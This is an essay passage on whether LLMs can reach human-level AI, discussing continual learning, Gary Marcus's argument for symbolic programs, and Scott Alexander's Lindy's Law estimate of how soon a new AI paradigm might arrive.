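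Developers partly make up for this with memory outside the network. An agent can save notes on what worked and read them before its next task, as the best competition system for the ARC games does. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to AI research. An LLM with fixed weights reads records of real experiments in its prompt and predicts how proposed ones will turn out. The system then runs a few of the most promising proposals and adds the results to the records, which improves later predictions. The system learns from consequences in this way, but the knowledge is stored in the records rather than in the model.

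The model can only read so many notes at once, and some skills are hard to put into words. For example, a person can't learn to ride a bicycle from written instructions, however good they are.

The obvious solution is continual learning, in which the weights keep changing after release. The main obstacle is that new training tends to erase old knowledge. For example, a model with one weight, y = wx, might learn w = 2 from its first task. If the second task requires w = 3, gradient descent moves the weight to 3, and the model then gets the first task wrong. A large network has room for both tasks, but the loss on the new examples doesn't include its errors on the old task. Developers can mix old examples with the new, but doing this for every user would be expensive, and a company would also have to check that each changed model was still safe.

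Researchers are working on models that keep learning after training. *Nested Learning* (2025) proposes networks whose parts change at different speeds, so that some take up new information quickly while others preserve older knowledge. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a world model for robots, developed with LeCun, that adjusts while it plans. If an object turns out lighter than expected, the model can adapt instead of relying only on its earlier training. This is a much smaller problem than getting an assistant to learn a new profession over a year.

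Of the four supposed gaps, the lack of continual learning is the easiest to see in current LLMs. Whether it rules out human-level intelligence depends on how that term is defined. Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form new conscious memories after brain surgery in 1953, could still reason and hold a conversation, and he scored above average on intelligence tests. But he could not live independently, and an AI with the same problem would have trouble replacing an employee who learns on the job.

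### Symbols and programs

Marcus's objection goes back to an experiment from the 1990s. He trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers. The networks could copy some even numbers they had not seen before, but they systematically failed on odd ones, as he recalls in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, an interview with Leah Hoffmann.

The cause is how gradient descent works. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, as in 0110 or 1010. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies, so if the last digit is always 0, the weights attached to it never change during training. Given 0111, nothing in its training would lead the network to output a final 1. A person would see that the rule is to copy every digit, and would apply it to digits that had never varied.

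Marcus concludes that neural networks learn their training examples and similar cases, but not the abstract rule behind them. Symbolic programs can express such a rule. The instruction "output x" works for every x because x is a variable that can stand for anything. He therefore wants neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, and he cites DeepMind's protein-structure system AlphaFold as a success. He expects AI to need more than this combination.

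A current LLM can copy an odd number after seeing only even ones in its prompt. It has learned about copying from a wide range of text, so Marcus can reply that the task is now close to its training data. The experiment shows a weakness in networks trained from scratch on one narrow task, but it can't show how much pretraining has reduced it.

LLMs also write and run programs. If someone asks for the product of two 20-digit numbers, the model can write a line of code, and an ordinary interpreter computes the exact answer. The interpreter manipulates symbols by fixed rules, so one can fairly call the whole system neurosymbolic. On that reading, Marcus was right that networks benefit from symbols, and the companies he criticised have adopted his idea.

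Their defenders can answer that nobody had to build the symbolic part into the network. In classical AI, people had to write the rules, but the LLM learned from text to write programs itself, and it determines when to use one.

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) shows how the division of labour can work. An LLM sees a record of events in a small, partly hidden environment and proposes a program that might explain them. A separate procedure tests the program against the observations, and the LLM uses the result to correct it. Weaker LLMs often failed to write a usable program and earned almost no reward, while those strong enough to write one performed about equally well. Both parts were necessary, but whether the system worked at all depended on the quality of the neural part. Symbols also helped in the ARC experiments with Schema, where a model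 did worse when it wrote its theory in prose instead of code.

Whether LLMs are a *sufficient route* depends less on the label than on who has to supply the missing part. If LLMs can write whatever symbolic programs they need, Marcus's argument gives no reason to expect them to stop short of human-level intelligence. If people must first invent a new way to join networks and rules, his argument does give a reason. The evidence from 2026 favours the first possibility for mathematics, code and puzzles, where a program can test the rules that a model proposes. There is much less evidence for it in everyday life. Marcus has long proposed a test of everyday understanding in which an AI watches a new film and explains why the characters acted as they did or why a line is ironic.

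### How soon a new paradigm could come

People who accept one of these arguments often conclude that human-level AI is far away. Scott Alexander disputed this in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), arguing that even if AI needs another breakthrough as important as the transformer, that breakthrough may come soon.

He bases his estimate on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If a years have passed without a comparable advance, the probability of one within the next t years is

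t / (a + t)

The formula follows from assuming that we live at a random moment between two advances. If a years of a T-year gap have passed, the fraction a/T is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The next advance comes within t years if T is at most a + t, which means a/T is at least a/(a + t). The probability of that is 1 − a/(a + t), or t/(a + t).

Alexander counts nine years since the transformer and sixteen since modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010:

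| Advance within | As large as the transformer (a = 9) | As large as deep learning (a = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 25% | 16% |
| 5 years | 36% | 24% |
| 9 years | 50% | 36% |
| 16 years | 64% | 50% |

He emphasises the 25% chances, which come after three years and a little over five years. Many people who expect LLMs to be enough think human-level AI will take about that long.

The formula doesn't measure how large the missing idea is, so the result depends heavily on which past advance one chooses for comparison. If the idea is only as large as chain of thought, which Alexander also lists and dates to 2024, a is 2 and there is an even chance of finding it within two years. If it is as large as the multilayer neural network, which he dates to 1967, a is 59 and it takes about 20 years to reach even a 25% chance. LeCun's proposal keeps deep learning and Marcus's keeps part of it, so neither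 requires starting again from 1967.

A comparable advance also might not supply what LLMs lack. If there is a 25% chance of a breakthrough within three years, and half of such breakthroughs would supply what is missing, the chance of getting a necessary one is 12.5%. If AI needs two separate breakthroughs, say in continual learning and in understanding the physical world, and each has an independent 25% chance within three years, the chance of getting both is about 6%.

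Alexander's estimate treats the present as a random moment, so it leaves out everything we know about the present. He thinks this makes the estimate too cautious, because there are far more AI researchers than before and AI is beginning to help them. He argues that growth in the number of researchers has usually made up for the easiest discoveries having already been made. That is plausible, but most of the new researchers and money have gone into LLMs. Alexander also says that leading companies won't risk pursuing alternatives while LLMs keep improving, which would delay a new paradigm.

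A new method would also take time to develop. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but Alexander attributes most of that time to building larger models. Companies now have enormous computing capacity, which would shorten the delay if the new method runs well on the same chips. It might not, because companies have spent years adapting their chips and software to transformers. Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software.

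So the exact percentages deserve little confidence, but Alexander is right to criticize the usual inference from "LLMs are not enough" to "human-level AI is decades away," which needs a further argument about how hard the missing part is to find. He also expects that if LLMs stall, companies will try researchers' existing alternatives and progress will resume from where it stopped. The history of translation only partly supports him. Researchers were already trying neural networks for translation in the 1990s, but the field did not adopt them until the mid-2010s, after hardware had improved.
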